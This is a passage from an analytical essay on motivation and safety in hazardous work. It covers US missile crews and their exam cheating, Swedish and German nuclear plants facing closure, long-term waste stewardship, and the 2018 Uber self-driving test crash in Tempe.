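Lowther believes that American missile crews lost their sense of purpose after the Cold War. He argues that during the Cold War a commander could point to a clear enemy when a young officer asked why anyone should sit underground waiting. In 1992 the Air Force disbanded Strategic Air Command, which had run the bombers and missiles and given crews a strong identity. The missile force moved to a command focused mainly on tactical aircraft and then to one focused mainly on space, where officers heard that promotion depended on getting out of missiles. Lowther thinks that officers who felt undervalued and stuck in a dead-end career became more likely to make mistakes and break rules. He also blames shortages of money and staff.

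Welch and Harvey reported that launch officers were deeply committed, considered their work essential to national security, and were proud of how well they did it. In their account, the crews still believed in the mission, but the leaders above them did not act as though they believed in it.

If the crews had stopped caring, they would likely have done as little as they could get away with. Officers would likely have cheated because they had not studied, and missiles would likely have gone off alert because nobody followed up on repairs. Morale should improve when a serious enemy reappears, and forces whose mission nobody doubts should have fewer of these problems.

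If the crews still cared but worked under bad rules, we would expect them to have kept the missiles running at their own expense and cheated mainly where the rules demanded perfection. We would also expect similar scandals in other forces with similar exams, even those whose mission was secure. New exam rules should reduce the cheating even if world politics doesn't change.

On the cheating, the evidence fits Welch and Harvey better. Officers cheated to get perfect scores, and the missiles stayed on alert. The Navy also had a cheating scandal at its reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina, where sailors needed a qualification that included a demanding exam to become chief petty officers. The Navy's reactors drive submarines and aircraft carriers, which hardly anyone considered obsolete. The two scandals had much in common, including an exam that mattered more to people's careers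 than to their work. RAND's results also support their view, because maintenance chiefs and lieutenants served the same unfashionable missiles and mostly enjoyed it.

Lowther's view may still be right. Ambition explains the cheating about as well as commitment does, because an officer who no longer believed in the mission but still wanted a career would also have chased perfect scores. Crews may also have felt obliged to express pride to a team led by a retired general and a retired admiral. The launch officers who spoke to RAND disagreed, on average, that they enjoyed their job.

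One small piece of evidence about the years before 1991 is a single unverified comment beneath Lowther's article. A reader who identified himself as a launch officer from 1973 to 1977 wrote that crews in his day already called the way superiors treated them "Management By Fear". If he was right, crews were afraid of their superiors even when the enemy was obvious. Nobody seems to have surveyed crews during the Cold War in a way that would allow a proper comparison, so a decline in their sense of purpose is plausible but unproven.

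The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. An officer could believe in the mission and still doubt that a careful alert made any difference, as may have happened at Peach Bottom. Welch and Harvey's evidence of pride mostly concerns belief in the mission. It would be hard to keep believing in the value of careful work after reporting a fault and waiting five years for a repair, or after seeing colleagues promoted on exam scores that everyone knew were inflated. Leaders who acted this way could have damaged their crews' sense of purpose even if they never criticized the mission.

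They would also have damaged internal legitimacy. Tyler and Blader's surveys suggest that people defer to rules mainly when they think the rule-makers are fair. If so, officers who thought the exams were unfair had less reason to be honest about them. Almost every launch officer in RAND's groups criticized leaders or culture. This evidence is firmer than any available on whether they had stopped believing in nuclear deterrence.

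### Changes to exams, training and money

After the scandal, the Air Force asked junior staff to interview their own colleagues about what was wrong. They spoke to 835 people and surveyed another 1,800 at the three bases, then made more than 300 recommendations. A year later, according to Lowther, the Air Force had carried out or was carrying out 98 per cent of them.

The Air Force changed the exams first, marking them pass or fail, which removed the reason to share answers for a perfect score. It then replaced the monthly test with an extra monthly session in a simulator, where crews could make mistakes without being taken off duty. Bainbridge recommended something similar for operators who rarely need their skills. The sessions also give instructors a better idea of what crews can do, because an officer who is afraid of making a mistake will avoid anything difficult.

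Crew commanders were to take more responsibility for training their deputies, and instructors moved back into the squadrons that did the alerts. Under a new career pattern, officers would spend three years on alert duty, then three as instructors or evaluators. This would give trainers more experience, but promotion would still mean leaving the control centre. Welch and Harvey had wanted to reward alert duty itself, for example with a badge for completing 200 alerts.

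The Air Force also moved $160 million to the missile force. It bought 95 four-wheel-drive trucks, replaced tools that were up to 40 years old and thoroughly cleaned the control centres. The command that runs the bombers and missiles received money for 1,102 more posts, over 700 of them in the missile force. This spending may have done more for morale than any speech, because it brought leaders' actions closer to their words.

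Lowther was impressed by the difference when he returned to the bases and interviewed more than 50 people. But he had taken part in the original investigation, and he visited while the scandal was still fresh and senior leaders were paying attention. Some of the more experienced officers told him they worried that a new commander would move the money elsewhere. They had good reason to worry, because Welch and Harvey had found that attention faded soon after the reforms of 2007 and 2008.

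### Counting recommendations and measuring morale

The Department of Defense turned the 2014 reviews into a list of 247 tasks for its branches. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tracked progress on them for several years. By May 2021 the department had closed 165 of the tasks, and another 11 were awaiting final approval, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021). Some of the remaining tasks involved new equipment that would take many years to arrive.

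A closed task shows that somebody acted, but not that the action worked. The department planned to judge the success of many of the tasks partly by its command climate surveys, which commanders give their units each year. GAO examined the survey data for the forces that guard nuclear weapons, not for launch crews, and found the results too unreliable for this purpose.

Staff entered the wrong codes for some survey answers, which credited them to the wrong unit, and some commanders skipped the survey in certain years. The questions changed so often that it was hard to compare one year with another. Before 2020 the survey had no category for morale. It was designed to help commanders deal with current problems, not to track morale over time.

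Low response rates were a more basic problem. In the Air Force, an average of 37 per cent of people replied between 2014 and 2019. If, for example, 60 per cent of them had said morale was good, the true figure could have been anywhere from 22 to 85 per cent, depending on what everyone else thought. People who have given up on their leaders may be especially unlikely to fill in a form for them, in which case the survey would miss the people whose answers matter most. The office that took over the survey had started to fix some of these faults by 2021.

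GAO also interviewed guards and their leaders at the nuclear bases. The guards said that extra pay for service in the missile fields had raised morale. The Air Force had also funded more than 860 additional guard posts since 2014, but guards still worked long hours, and some bought their own cold-weather clothing. The Air Force had limited how long people stayed at a base, partly to make these postings more bearable, but there was also concern that the limits could reduce the number of staff with nuclear experience.

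The Department of Defense had meanwhile chosen four long-term issues to monitor, one of which was staffing and culture. It had planned to track them on a single computer display but dropped the idea as too expensive, and by 2021 it had no replacement. It agreed to GAO's recommendation that it find another way to track them. A new oversight group of senior officials was responsible for doing so. The department had set up the group in January 2021, but it had not met by August.

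## Nuclear plants with a closing date, and the sites left behind

Missile crews heard officials wonder whether the country still needed them. Nuclear operators in Sweden and Germany got a clearer message, because their parliaments voted to close the plants. They then had to run the reactors safely, in some cases for more than a decade, for a society that had decided it didn't want the plants. Their experience is the nearest thing to a natural test of what happens when hazardous work loses its public purpose. But the effect of losing that purpose is hard to isolate, because a closing date also threatens jobs, makes new equipment harder to justify and gives skilled people a reason to leave. The published evidence is mostly about staffing and safety events, with little on what operators believed.

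### Waiting for a decision in Sweden

After the Three Mile Island accident, Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, and parliament decided to eventually phase out the country's 12 reactors. In 1997 it adopted a bill to close the two reactors at Barsebäck first, one by July 1998 and the other by July 2001. The owner went to court, and for years the staff did not know when their plant would close. Barsebäck 1 finally closed in November 1999. Barsebäck 2 ran until May 2005 because its closure was repeatedly postponed for lack of renewable electricity to replace it.

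The regulator, the Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI), found plenty of research on how to take a reactor apart and very little on the people who would be working there. In 1998 Nancy Durbin, Anna Lekberg and Barbara Melber presented a paper for SKI, *Potential Effects of Organizational Uncertainty on Safety*. They drew on research into organisations facing mergers, cuts and closures, so their conclusions about reactors are informed predictions rather than measurements. Their main point was that uncertainty affects people as soon as they think the plant might close, which can be years before anyone changes the equipment or procedures.

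Some workers leave, and may take a worse job out of fear even if the plant was unlikely to close. Those who stay then have more work and fewer experienced colleagues to ask, and the plant loses knowledge that nobody wrote down. Some of them also contribute less, especially if they think the employer has broken its promises, as Tyler's work on fairness would suggest.

Another response is to carry on as usual, either because people deny that the plant will close or because they prefer to wait and see. Denial reduces anxiety for a while, but the organisation may have little time or money left to prepare when the decision comes.

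Managers may also postpone whatever can wait, including purchases, routine maintenance and training. Durbin and colleagues compare this to driving on worn tyres because you might sell the car. These delays can directly cause equipment to fail. Staff also notice the delays and conclude that safety has become a low priority, much as missile crews did when their repair requests went unanswered for years.

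Durbin and colleagues were more positive about planning for several possible futures. Such plans give people some control over what happens to them in each future, though they don't predict which one will happen. A plant that expects to lose skilled workers can arrange training with local colleges in advance. A company with less work can shorten everyone's hours instead of laying some people off, which keeps the staff together and makes their jobs more secure.

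A company faces a harder choice when it cuts staff before the outcome is clear. Paying volunteers to leave gives each person more control, but the people the company most needs may go. The company can instead identify the skills it needs, pay the people who have them to stay, and give everyone else a timetable for leaving. This is safer for the plant, but those told to leave may feel betrayed.

The dispute over closure can also change who runs the company. When the greatest uncertainty is legal or political, lawyers may move into senior posts and make decisions without understanding the effects on safety. A company can counter this by protecting its technical staff from the dispute so they can do their work.

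### Monthly reports and a five-year guarantee

SKI was concerned that Barsebäck was running under great uncertainty and that its staff might lose motivation or leave. While the politicians and courts were still deciding, SKI required the owner to write special safety reports, first on running both reactors until one closed and then on running Barsebäck 2 alone. The owner also had to report monthly on the staff's competence and motivation, the safety culture, maintenance and several other matters. SKI planned to have two of its own people on site when the decision came, and to inspect staffing and organisation within six months of the closure.

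The owner guaranteed all staff employment for five years. During that time their jobs did not depend on the reactor staying open, which removed the main reason to take the first job that came along. The guarantee could not make anyone believe in the plant's future, but an operator with a secure income can afford to stay and do the work properly even if the reactor is going to close.

The owner also surveyed the working climate, collected knowledge from departing staff, and invited the World Association of Nuclear Operators, an industry body, to send reviewers from other plants. SKI asked for an analysis of control room staffing and a set procedure for any further reorganisation. In May 2000 the plant moved to a new structure designed for decommissioning, the long process of emptying, cleaning and dismantling a closed reactor.

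Barsebäck 1 still had to be looked after once it had closed. At an American site with one closed reactor and one in operation, both the company and the regulator had paid too little attention to the closed one. Barsebäck therefore used the same shift crews for both its reactors. One operator on each shift was responsible for Barsebäck 1, and the operators rotated through the job.

The rotation shared a dull duty fairly. This mattered because SKI did not allow dismantling at any site until every reactor there had closed, so for more than five years the operator assigned to Barsebäck 1 looked after a reactor that could neither produce electricity nor be dismantled. Decommissioning can give a workforce a new goal and a new skill to be proud of, but most of that work at Barsebäck had to wait until the second reactor closed.

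SKI concluded that the long wait for a decision had created safety concerns, and that overseeing the closure took more time and money than it expected. Its account is better evidence of what a regulator can require than of whether those requirements worked, because SKI published no comparison with a plant that lacked the guarantee or the monthly reports.

### Germany's endgame

Germany twice decided to abandon nuclear power. Under a 2001 agreement, each plant could produce a fixed amount of electricity before it had to close. A new government reversed this in October 2010 and allowed all 17 reactors to run until at least 2036. The Fukushima accident in Japan happened five months later. In June 2011 the government shut eight reactors immediately and gave the other nine fixed closing dates between 2015 and 2022.

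Schöbel, Hertwig and Rieskamp (2018), in *Phasing Out a Risky Technology*, asked whether closing dates could make plants less safe. Their *endgame hypothesis* comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each person's result depends partly on what others do. Suppose two people meet repeatedly, and each can either cooperate or cheat. If they know which meeting is the last, neither has a future relationship to protect then, so a selfish person cheats. Both can foresee this, so they also gain nothing by cooperating at the second-to-last meeting, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier one. In experiments, however, people usually cooperate at first and become more selfish as the end approaches.

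For a reactor, the hypothesis is that companies, managers and staff will put their own interests further ahead of safety as the closing date gets nearer. A company might skip an upgrade that would take years to install, and an engineer might spend working hours applying for jobs.

The comparison has limits, because an accident on the last day would harm the crew as much as one on any other day, and a company that owns several plants still has a reputation to protect after one of them closes. The hypothesis therefore applies best to spending that brings benefits slowly, and less well to precautions that protect the people taking them.

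In July 2012, Germany's Reactor Safety Commission, a panel of experts that advises the federal government, warned that the loss of know-how and motivation among plant staff could endanger nuclear safety. It urged managers not to treat their workforce as a difficult and marginal group, and to offer staff ways to continue their careers. In 2016 it repeated the warning and recommended that companies record and monitor the skills of all their employees.

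Schöbel and colleagues first looked for signs of an endgame in the public record. They found that relations between the companies and the state were deteriorating. In 2014 the utilities proposed to hand their reactors and the associated risks to a public trust, along with about €30 billion they had set aside for dismantling and waste. Three of them sued the government over the phase-out. The utility RWE tried to negotiate a 25 per cent pay cut for its power generation staff. The nuclear division of E.ON, another utility, announced that it would cut at least half its workforce by 2026. German universities were short of students in nuclear safety.

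All this would worry anyone working in a control room, but it shows how companies dealt with politicians, unions and money. They could have fought the government in court and still maintained their reactors well.

### Safety spending in an imaginary plant

The researchers then ran two online experiments. In the first, 62 people each managed an imaginary chemical plant. They earned 10 points for each year without an accident and lost 30 for each year with one. The chance of an accident started at 5 per cent. Each year they could spend 4 points on safety to keep the next year's risk the same. If they didn't, the risk rose by a fifth, for example from 5 to 6 per cent.

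Half the participants knew that each plant would close after ten years. For the other half, each plant always had a 90 per cent chance of running for another year. Everyone made 120 decisions across 12 plants.

With a known closing date, spending on safety stops being profitable long before the end. An accident costs 40 points in all, the 30 lost and the 10 not earned. Suppose a manager has kept the risk at 5 per cent, is deciding whether to spend this year and will not spend again. With *r* years remaining after this one, spending now reduces the expected losses by

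2 × (1.2ʳ − 1) points

In year three, with seven years to go, spending on safety saves about 5.2 points, more than the 4 it costs. In year four it saves 3.97 points, slightly less than it costs. In year ten it saves nothing, because no later year can benefit. A purely selfish manager would therefore pay for safety only in the first three years, but would pay every year if there were no closing date in sight.

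The second experiment tested whether people would behave better if others could get hurt. The researchers told some participants that they would be in a group of four, and that an accident at one person's plant would take 15 points from each of the other three. Someone who cared about the others' points as much as their own should then have paid for safety in the first six years.

| Share of decisions to pay for safety | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
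|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, known closing date | 54% | 59% | 36% |
| First experiment, no closing date | 56% | 66% | 71% |
| Second experiment, known closing date | 57% | 60% | 45% |
| Second experiment, no closing date | 54% | 64% | 69% |
| Second experiment, known closing date, others share the loss | 53% | 53% | 41% |
| Second experiment, no closing date, others share the loss | 48% | 60% | 67% |

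Participants with a known closing date spent less on safety in the last few years, unlike those without one. Putting other people's points at risk made no reliable difference. This weakens the hope that concern for the public will prevent safety cuts before a closure, but the participants never met or heard from the others in their group.

The stakes were also tiny, with 30 points worth one and a half cents in the first experiment. In the second, the researchers recruited 427 people but analysed only 115, mainly because they excluded anyone who took many online surveys or failed a test on the rules. The exclusions were sensible, but even among those who passed the test, more than two in five paid for safety in the last year, when it could no longer prevent anything. Some may have acted on principle and others out of habit.

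The experiments are reasonable evidence that a closing date can change how managers spend money, but they did not test an operator's attention at night.

### Events before and after the two decisions

German plants must report every event that could matter for safety, including malfunctions and unexpected shutdowns. For their third method, Schöbel and colleagues compared the number of reports in the five years before and after each phase-out decision.

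They found no rise in reportable events after 2011. The eight reactors that ran throughout the period averaged 2.40 events each per half-year before the decision and 2.35 after it. Reports increased at four reactors and decreased at the other four. The largest increase was at Philippsburg 2, from 41 events to 55.

This result is less reassuring than it seems because the totals are small, with 192 events before and 188 after. If the events were independent, a rough calculation puts the true change between a fall of about 20 per cent and a rise of about 20 per cent, so a modest decline in safety could easily go unnoticed.

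After the 2001 agreement, by contrast, the average for 17 reactors rose 39 per cent, from 2.79 reported events per half-year to 3.87. Reports increased at 15 of the 17, which is very unlikely to have happened by chance.

However, the timing does not fit well with the idea that people took less care as closure approached, because reports should then have kept rising. The 17 reactors reported 38 events in the first half of 2001 and 67 in the second half, then between 53 and 73 per half-year for the next five years, with no clear upward trend. A sudden jump followed by a plateau looks more like a change in what plants reported, or in some other condition that affected all of them at once.

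The two agreements also gave operators different incentives to report problems. Under the 2001 agreement, an operator that stopped a reactor for repairs lost nothing in the long run, because the reactor could produce its remaining electricity later. From 2011, the income lost during a stoppage was gone for good. Schöbel and colleagues suggest that this may have made operators more willing to report problems after 2001 and more reluctant after 2011. If so, part of the first increase in reported events came from more honest reporting, and the later stability could hide a real decline in safety. They present this as speculation, and add that Fukushima may have made everyone more cautious.

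Barsebäck is the only other case they considered comparable. Reports at Barsebäck 2 rose from 21 in 2002 to 48 in 2004, the year before it closed, while the average at Sweden's ten other working reactors rose only from about 27 to 29. The reactor also produced more electricity in 2004 than in any previous year, so the crew may have been working it harder.

The longer record weakens this example. The 21 events in 2002 were the reactor's lowest total since at least 1990, and it reported 59 in 1994, when no closing date was in sight. In its last five months it reported 13, a rate of about 31 a year, well below the 2004 figure. Barsebäck 1 reported 32 events in 1996, 33 in 1997, 32 in 1998 and 24 in 1999, when it closed in November. If operations there had deteriorated as closure approached, reported events would have risen.

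### What an event count can miss

Staff can only report problems they notice. If an operator skips a check and nothing has gone wrong behind the panel, there is no event to report. The same operator might also miss a small fault that a more careful colleague would have reported. Carelessness could therefore reduce the number of reports for a while, and a conscientious crew could have a worse record than a careless one.

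Managers also have some freedom to decide whether a problem is serious enough to report. A simple count gives a trivial fault the same weight as a dangerous one, as it did in the invented plant whose upgrade removed mostly routine faults.

Some of the damage from neglect takes years to appear. A company that stops training new engineers in 2012 may not run short of them until 2020. German law required a comprehensive safety review of each plant every ten years, but waived it if the plant would close within three years of the next review's due date. The three reactors due to close in 2022 had their last comprehensive review in 2009. Schöbel and colleagues doubted that the waiver was wise, since it removed a check during the years when an endgame was most likely.

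Isar 2, Neckarwestheim 2 and Emsland ran slightly longer than planned. BASE's *The nuclear phase-out in Germany* explains that after Russia invaded Ukraine, parliament amended the law in November 2022 to keep the three reactors available through the winter. They shut down on 15 April 2023, when their last comprehensive reviews were more than 13 years old.

The federal environment ministry's *Report by the Government of the Federal Republic of Germany* (BMUKN, 2025) lists 76 reportable events nationwide in 2018, 43 in 2022, 36 in 2023 and 29 in 2024. From 2015 to 2024, only two events reached level 1 on the international severity scale, which goes up to 7, and none went higher. From 2022 onwards, every event was in the least urgent of the three German reporting categories.

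The totals fell partly because fewer reactors were running, and they include plants that had already closed, so they can't show whether each working plant became safer. They do show that Germany ran its last reactors to the end without a serious reported accident, despite the lawsuits, the job cuts and the commission's warnings.

### Fixed dates or open ones

The Swedish and German studies seem to support opposite policies. SKI thought that years of uncertainty had created safety concerns at Barsebäck. In the German experiments, people kept paying for safety only if they did not know when the plant would close.

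Schöbel and colleagues considered keeping closing dates secret from employees but rejected the idea as unfair. They preferred the approach in Switzerland, which will not replace its reactors but lets each one run for as long as it meets the safety requirements. A Swiss company that neglects its reactor risks losing it early, so it still has a financial reason to spend on safety. Its staff still face uncertainty, but their work can affect how long the plant runs. At Barsebäck, the closing date depended on courts, politicians and the supply of renewable electricity, and staff could not change it by working carefully.

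A government that wants a fixed closing date can still reduce the harm by guaranteeing jobs, keeping up full reviews until the plant closes, and preparing staff for their next jobs. In 2017, 234 of the world's working reactors were more than 30 years old, and Schöbel and colleagues proposed new engineering programmes in decommissioning to meet the coming demand. Operators who expected to work in that field would have a reason to keep learning, which they might otherwise lack in a plant's last years.

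### After the electricity stops

Closing a reactor removes the danger of an accident at full power, but people still have to handle radioactive material in a place that changes every week. Lambertus, Paßens and colleagues (2026), in *Sicherheitskultur in der Stilllegung* ("safety culture in decommissioning"), studied this work for GRS, a German organisation of nuclear safety experts. They analysed 54 events at German sites and 23 abroad, and interviewed 14 specialists from regulators, expert organisations and plant operators.

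A closed reactor still costs money but no longer earns any, and managers have to finish decommissioning it within a budget. Operators who used to repeat familiar tasks in familiar rooms now plan one-off jobs, and may find pipework that differs from the drawings or unexpected pockets of radioactivity. Contractors do much more of the work, and many of them have never worked in a nuclear plant.

Lambertus and colleagues traced the events to several recurring difficulties. Contractors and permanent staff had different habits and ideas about safety. Organisations built around routine had trouble adapting to projects, planning was too narrow, and operators, experts and regulators did not always work together well. In both the events and the interviews, they also found difficulty in keeping nuclear knowledge and skills.

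The researchers started from events and did not compare them with similar jobs that went well, so they could identify what tends to go wrong but not how often. Still, inattentive operators are not the main cause of any of these difficulties. A motivated crew could run into all of them if nobody remembered where a pipe had been moved in 1988.

They also describe a 2004 American survey by Findley of a company that decommissioned and demolished nuclear sites. About 1,600 of roughly 3,300 people replied. Attitudes to safety differed between sites, although they all used the same safety management system. People who did more of the physical work had a poorer opinion of how seriously the company took safety, so asking only managers would have given too favourable a picture.

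### Keeping a promise for generations

Some of the hazard will remain long after the buildings have gone. At the end of 2024, German reactor sites held 870 casks of used fuel and other highly radioactive waste in twelve storage halls. According to BMUKN, each site's storage licence lasts 40 years from the arrival of its first cask, which was between 2002 and 2007, so the licences run out between 2042 and 2047. Germany plans to choose a permanent site for this waste by 2031 and open it in about 2050. Even if it keeps to that schedule, the storage arrangements will need renewing, probably mostly by people who have not yet started their careers.

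Todd La Porte and Ann Keller of the University of California, Berkeley, described what such a task requires in *Assuring Institutional Constancy* (1996). Institutional constancy, or keeping safety commitments from one generation to the next, matters most when a technology benefits people now but may cause harm much later. In such cases the organisation can't learn by trial and error, because the people who made an error will be dead before anyone discovers it.

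La Porte and Keller set out two groups of conditions. The first concerns the will to keep the promise:

- The organisation has a formal goal of holding to the spirit of the original agreement.
- Its most respected leaders commit themselves to that goal in public and expect the same of their staff.
- Its everyday norms encourage each generation to take over the commitment from the last.
- Regulators and public groups outside it keep up the pressure.

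The second group concerns the means:

- The organisation has the skills and staff to keep its commitments, and rewards people for doing so.
- It spends enough on passing technical and institutional knowledge from one generation to the next.
- It pays for analysis of how present decisions will affect the distant future.
- It can detect early signs of failure and is certain to have the resources to put them right.

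These conditions are a reasoned proposal, since no one has watched a nuclear waste organisation for ten generations. They are demanding, and an organisation can fall short of them within a few years. Peach Bottom could not detect its own failure, and leaders of the American missile force broke public commitments.

In 2017, Germany's nuclear companies paid about €24 billion into a public fund, and the state took over responsibility for storing and disposing of their waste. The companies remained responsible for dismantling their plants. The money for waste no longer depends on whether a utility survives, so it is more secure than a promise from a company with no reactors left to run. But new engineers will still need to learn why the casks were packed in a certain way, and a future government could lose interest in the search for a disposal site.

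People who look after a storage hall also have little to motivate them. They succeed when nothing happens, they never see a finished product, and the people who benefit may not have been born yet. La Porte and Keller try to address part of this problem with their condition that organisations should reward constancy. For example, a manager could promote people for finding an ageing seal or an error in the records, which would make careful work visible within a single career.

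### Being trusted and deserving trust

The people who guard nuclear waste also need the consent of those who live near it. In the United States, the Department of Energy was responsible for finding a permanent site for used reactor fuel. In 1987 Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, despite strong opposition from the state. A task force chaired by La Porte examined why so few people trusted the department with radioactive waste, and concluded in 1993 that the distrust was widespread, rational and likely to last.

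La Porte and Daniel Metlay developed this work in *Hazards and Institutional Trustworthiness* (1996). They define trust as the belief that an institution will take your interests into account even when you could not recognise or stop a harmful decision. Confidence is the belief that it understands your interests, is competent to act on them and will go to great lengths to keep its word. They call an institution trustworthy when it inspires both trust and confidence.

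They argued that an institution that has lost trust must do things a trusted one can skip. It should involve local people early, answer them fully and quickly, and keep its agreements unless it changes them through a process everyone accepted beforehand. Senior leaders should visit the site and be available. Managers should set realistic schedules and look for their own mistakes before outsiders find them.

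These measures combine the aim of *being trusted*, which depends on what outsiders believe, with that of *deserving trust*, which depends on what the institution does. A measure can achieve one without the other. People may trust the site more after a senior official visits, even if the casks are no safer, and neighbours may never hear of a thorough internal review that makes the site much safer.

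Peach Bottom's neighbours could have trusted the plant in early 1987 while its operators were asleep. In Germany, people could have made the opposite error and distrusted plants that were run well. Nuclear power had lost *public legitimacy* there, in the sense that most politicians no longer thought companies should run reactors at all, but the crews may have worked as carefully as ever. The Reactor Safety Commission seems to have feared that employees would take the decision to end the industry as a finding that they were careless, and that they would lose their motivation when the public treated them as a problem.

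Greater trust is therefore a poor goal on its own. An institution that no longer deserves trust is safer with suspicious neighbours, because they will at least ask questions. Neighbours need a way to find out whether trust is justified. La Porte and Metlay's more useful measures would be awkward for a badly run site but little burden on a well-run one, such as giving a community money to detect problems for itself or letting outsiders take part in reviews.

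Schöbel and colleagues asked German plants for figures on near misses, staff turnover, workplace accidents and sick leave, any of which might have revealed a loss of care earlier than the official event reports. They tried repeatedly and through several channels, but did not get the figures.

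## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

Uber, the ride-hailing company, had better evidence of how carefully its operators worked than the German researchers could get. A camera in each of its self-driving test cars filmed the operator supervising it, but managers rarely looked at the video. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television programme on her phone.

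The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB had the car's data, the video of Vasquez and records from her streaming service.

### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph.

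| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, not moving | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Sometimes a vehicle, sometimes an unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not moving | Looking down |
| 2.5 | A bicycle travelling along the next lane | Looking down |
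| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | A bicycle in the car's path; an alert sounds | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | No change | Turns the steering wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The company knew that people did this, and used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for them.

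Two braking systems could still have helped. Volvo's system warns the driver of a collision and then brakes, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and nothing determined which command the brakes would follow if the systems conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and it had a reputation to protect, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that the standard car missed a dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

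Uber had deliberately limited its software's braking. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the software first waited one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, as it did 0.2 seconds before the impact.

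Herzberg might have survived without the delay. When it began, the car was roughly 73 feet from her. At the braking rate that police measured for that road, a car travelling at 43 mph needs about 68 feet to stop. Immediate full braking might therefore have stopped the car just short of her, or at least made the impact much slower than the actual 39 mph.

### How Uber came to depend on one person

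Vasquez had the skill and authority to intervene. She had completed three weeks of training and could take control at any moment by steering or braking. Earlier in the trip, she took over within three seconds of an alert that the software was disengaging. The NTSB found no evidence that she was tired. She failed to pay attention, and several of Uber's decisions had made such a failure more likely or more dangerous.

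Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat ready to take over, while the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. To run more cars, Uber then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to make recording easier. It made the change less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), while competitors such as Cruise still used two people.

This meant that the remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, with no second person to notice a hazard. Vasquez looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. If two people each did that independently, neither would be watching for about 12 per cent of the time. The real benefit of a second person would have been smaller because they had a laptop to look at, but they would also have seen the phone from the next seat.

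The test route was an 11-mile loop. Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times with the software in control. Repeating a route helps engineers compare versions of their software, but the operator also learns to expect nothing to happen, much as people in laboratory studies checked automation less when it was reliable. Uber required a break only after four and a half hours of continuous driving, whereas European baggage screeners normally stop after 20 minutes.

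Managers could have used the video to find out whether operators were watching the road. Uber told the NTSB that it checked recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, of whom Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. Managers had the authority to correct operators but seldom checked the video to see who needed correcting. They gave Vasquez a performance award for late 2017 based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, criteria that did not require anyone to check whether she watched the road.

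Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or formal safety plan. Its head of operations doubled as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The person running the tests was therefore also responsible for questioning them, which weakened the authority to stop unsafe testing. Uber had a reason for turning off Volvo's automatic braking, delaying its own and removing the second operator. But each decision made the company more dependent on the remaining operator, and nobody had the specific job of considering them together.

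### Findings and changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road and the driving system. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

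The NTSB considered how well people watch an automated system for failures and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task". It called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Bruce Landsberg, its vice chairman, also attributed automation complacency to Uber's managers, who had removed the second person from the car when everything seemed to be going well. ISHN's *NTSB report on deadly automated vehicle crash slams Uber for safety lack* reports that Robert Sumwalt, the chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of company decisions.

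Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two, and set up a separate safety department. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay from its own software. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

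These changes addressed the right weaknesses, but a slow one-mile loop was an easy test of them. Uber did not expect to complete its new safety management system until 2024. BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023) reports that in 2020 Uber announced the sale of the division to Aurora, another self-driving company, for $4 billion. Keeping the safety commitments would then depend on Aurora.

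The software of 2018 is now mainly of historical interest, but the problem of when to call on a person remains. A remote operator who helps a driverless car only when it signals does not have to watch a quiet road for hours. This works only if the car detects its difficulty early enough, and Uber's software did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact.

### What happened to Vasquez and to Uber

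In March 2019, prosecutors said Uber was not criminally liable, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). The company had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

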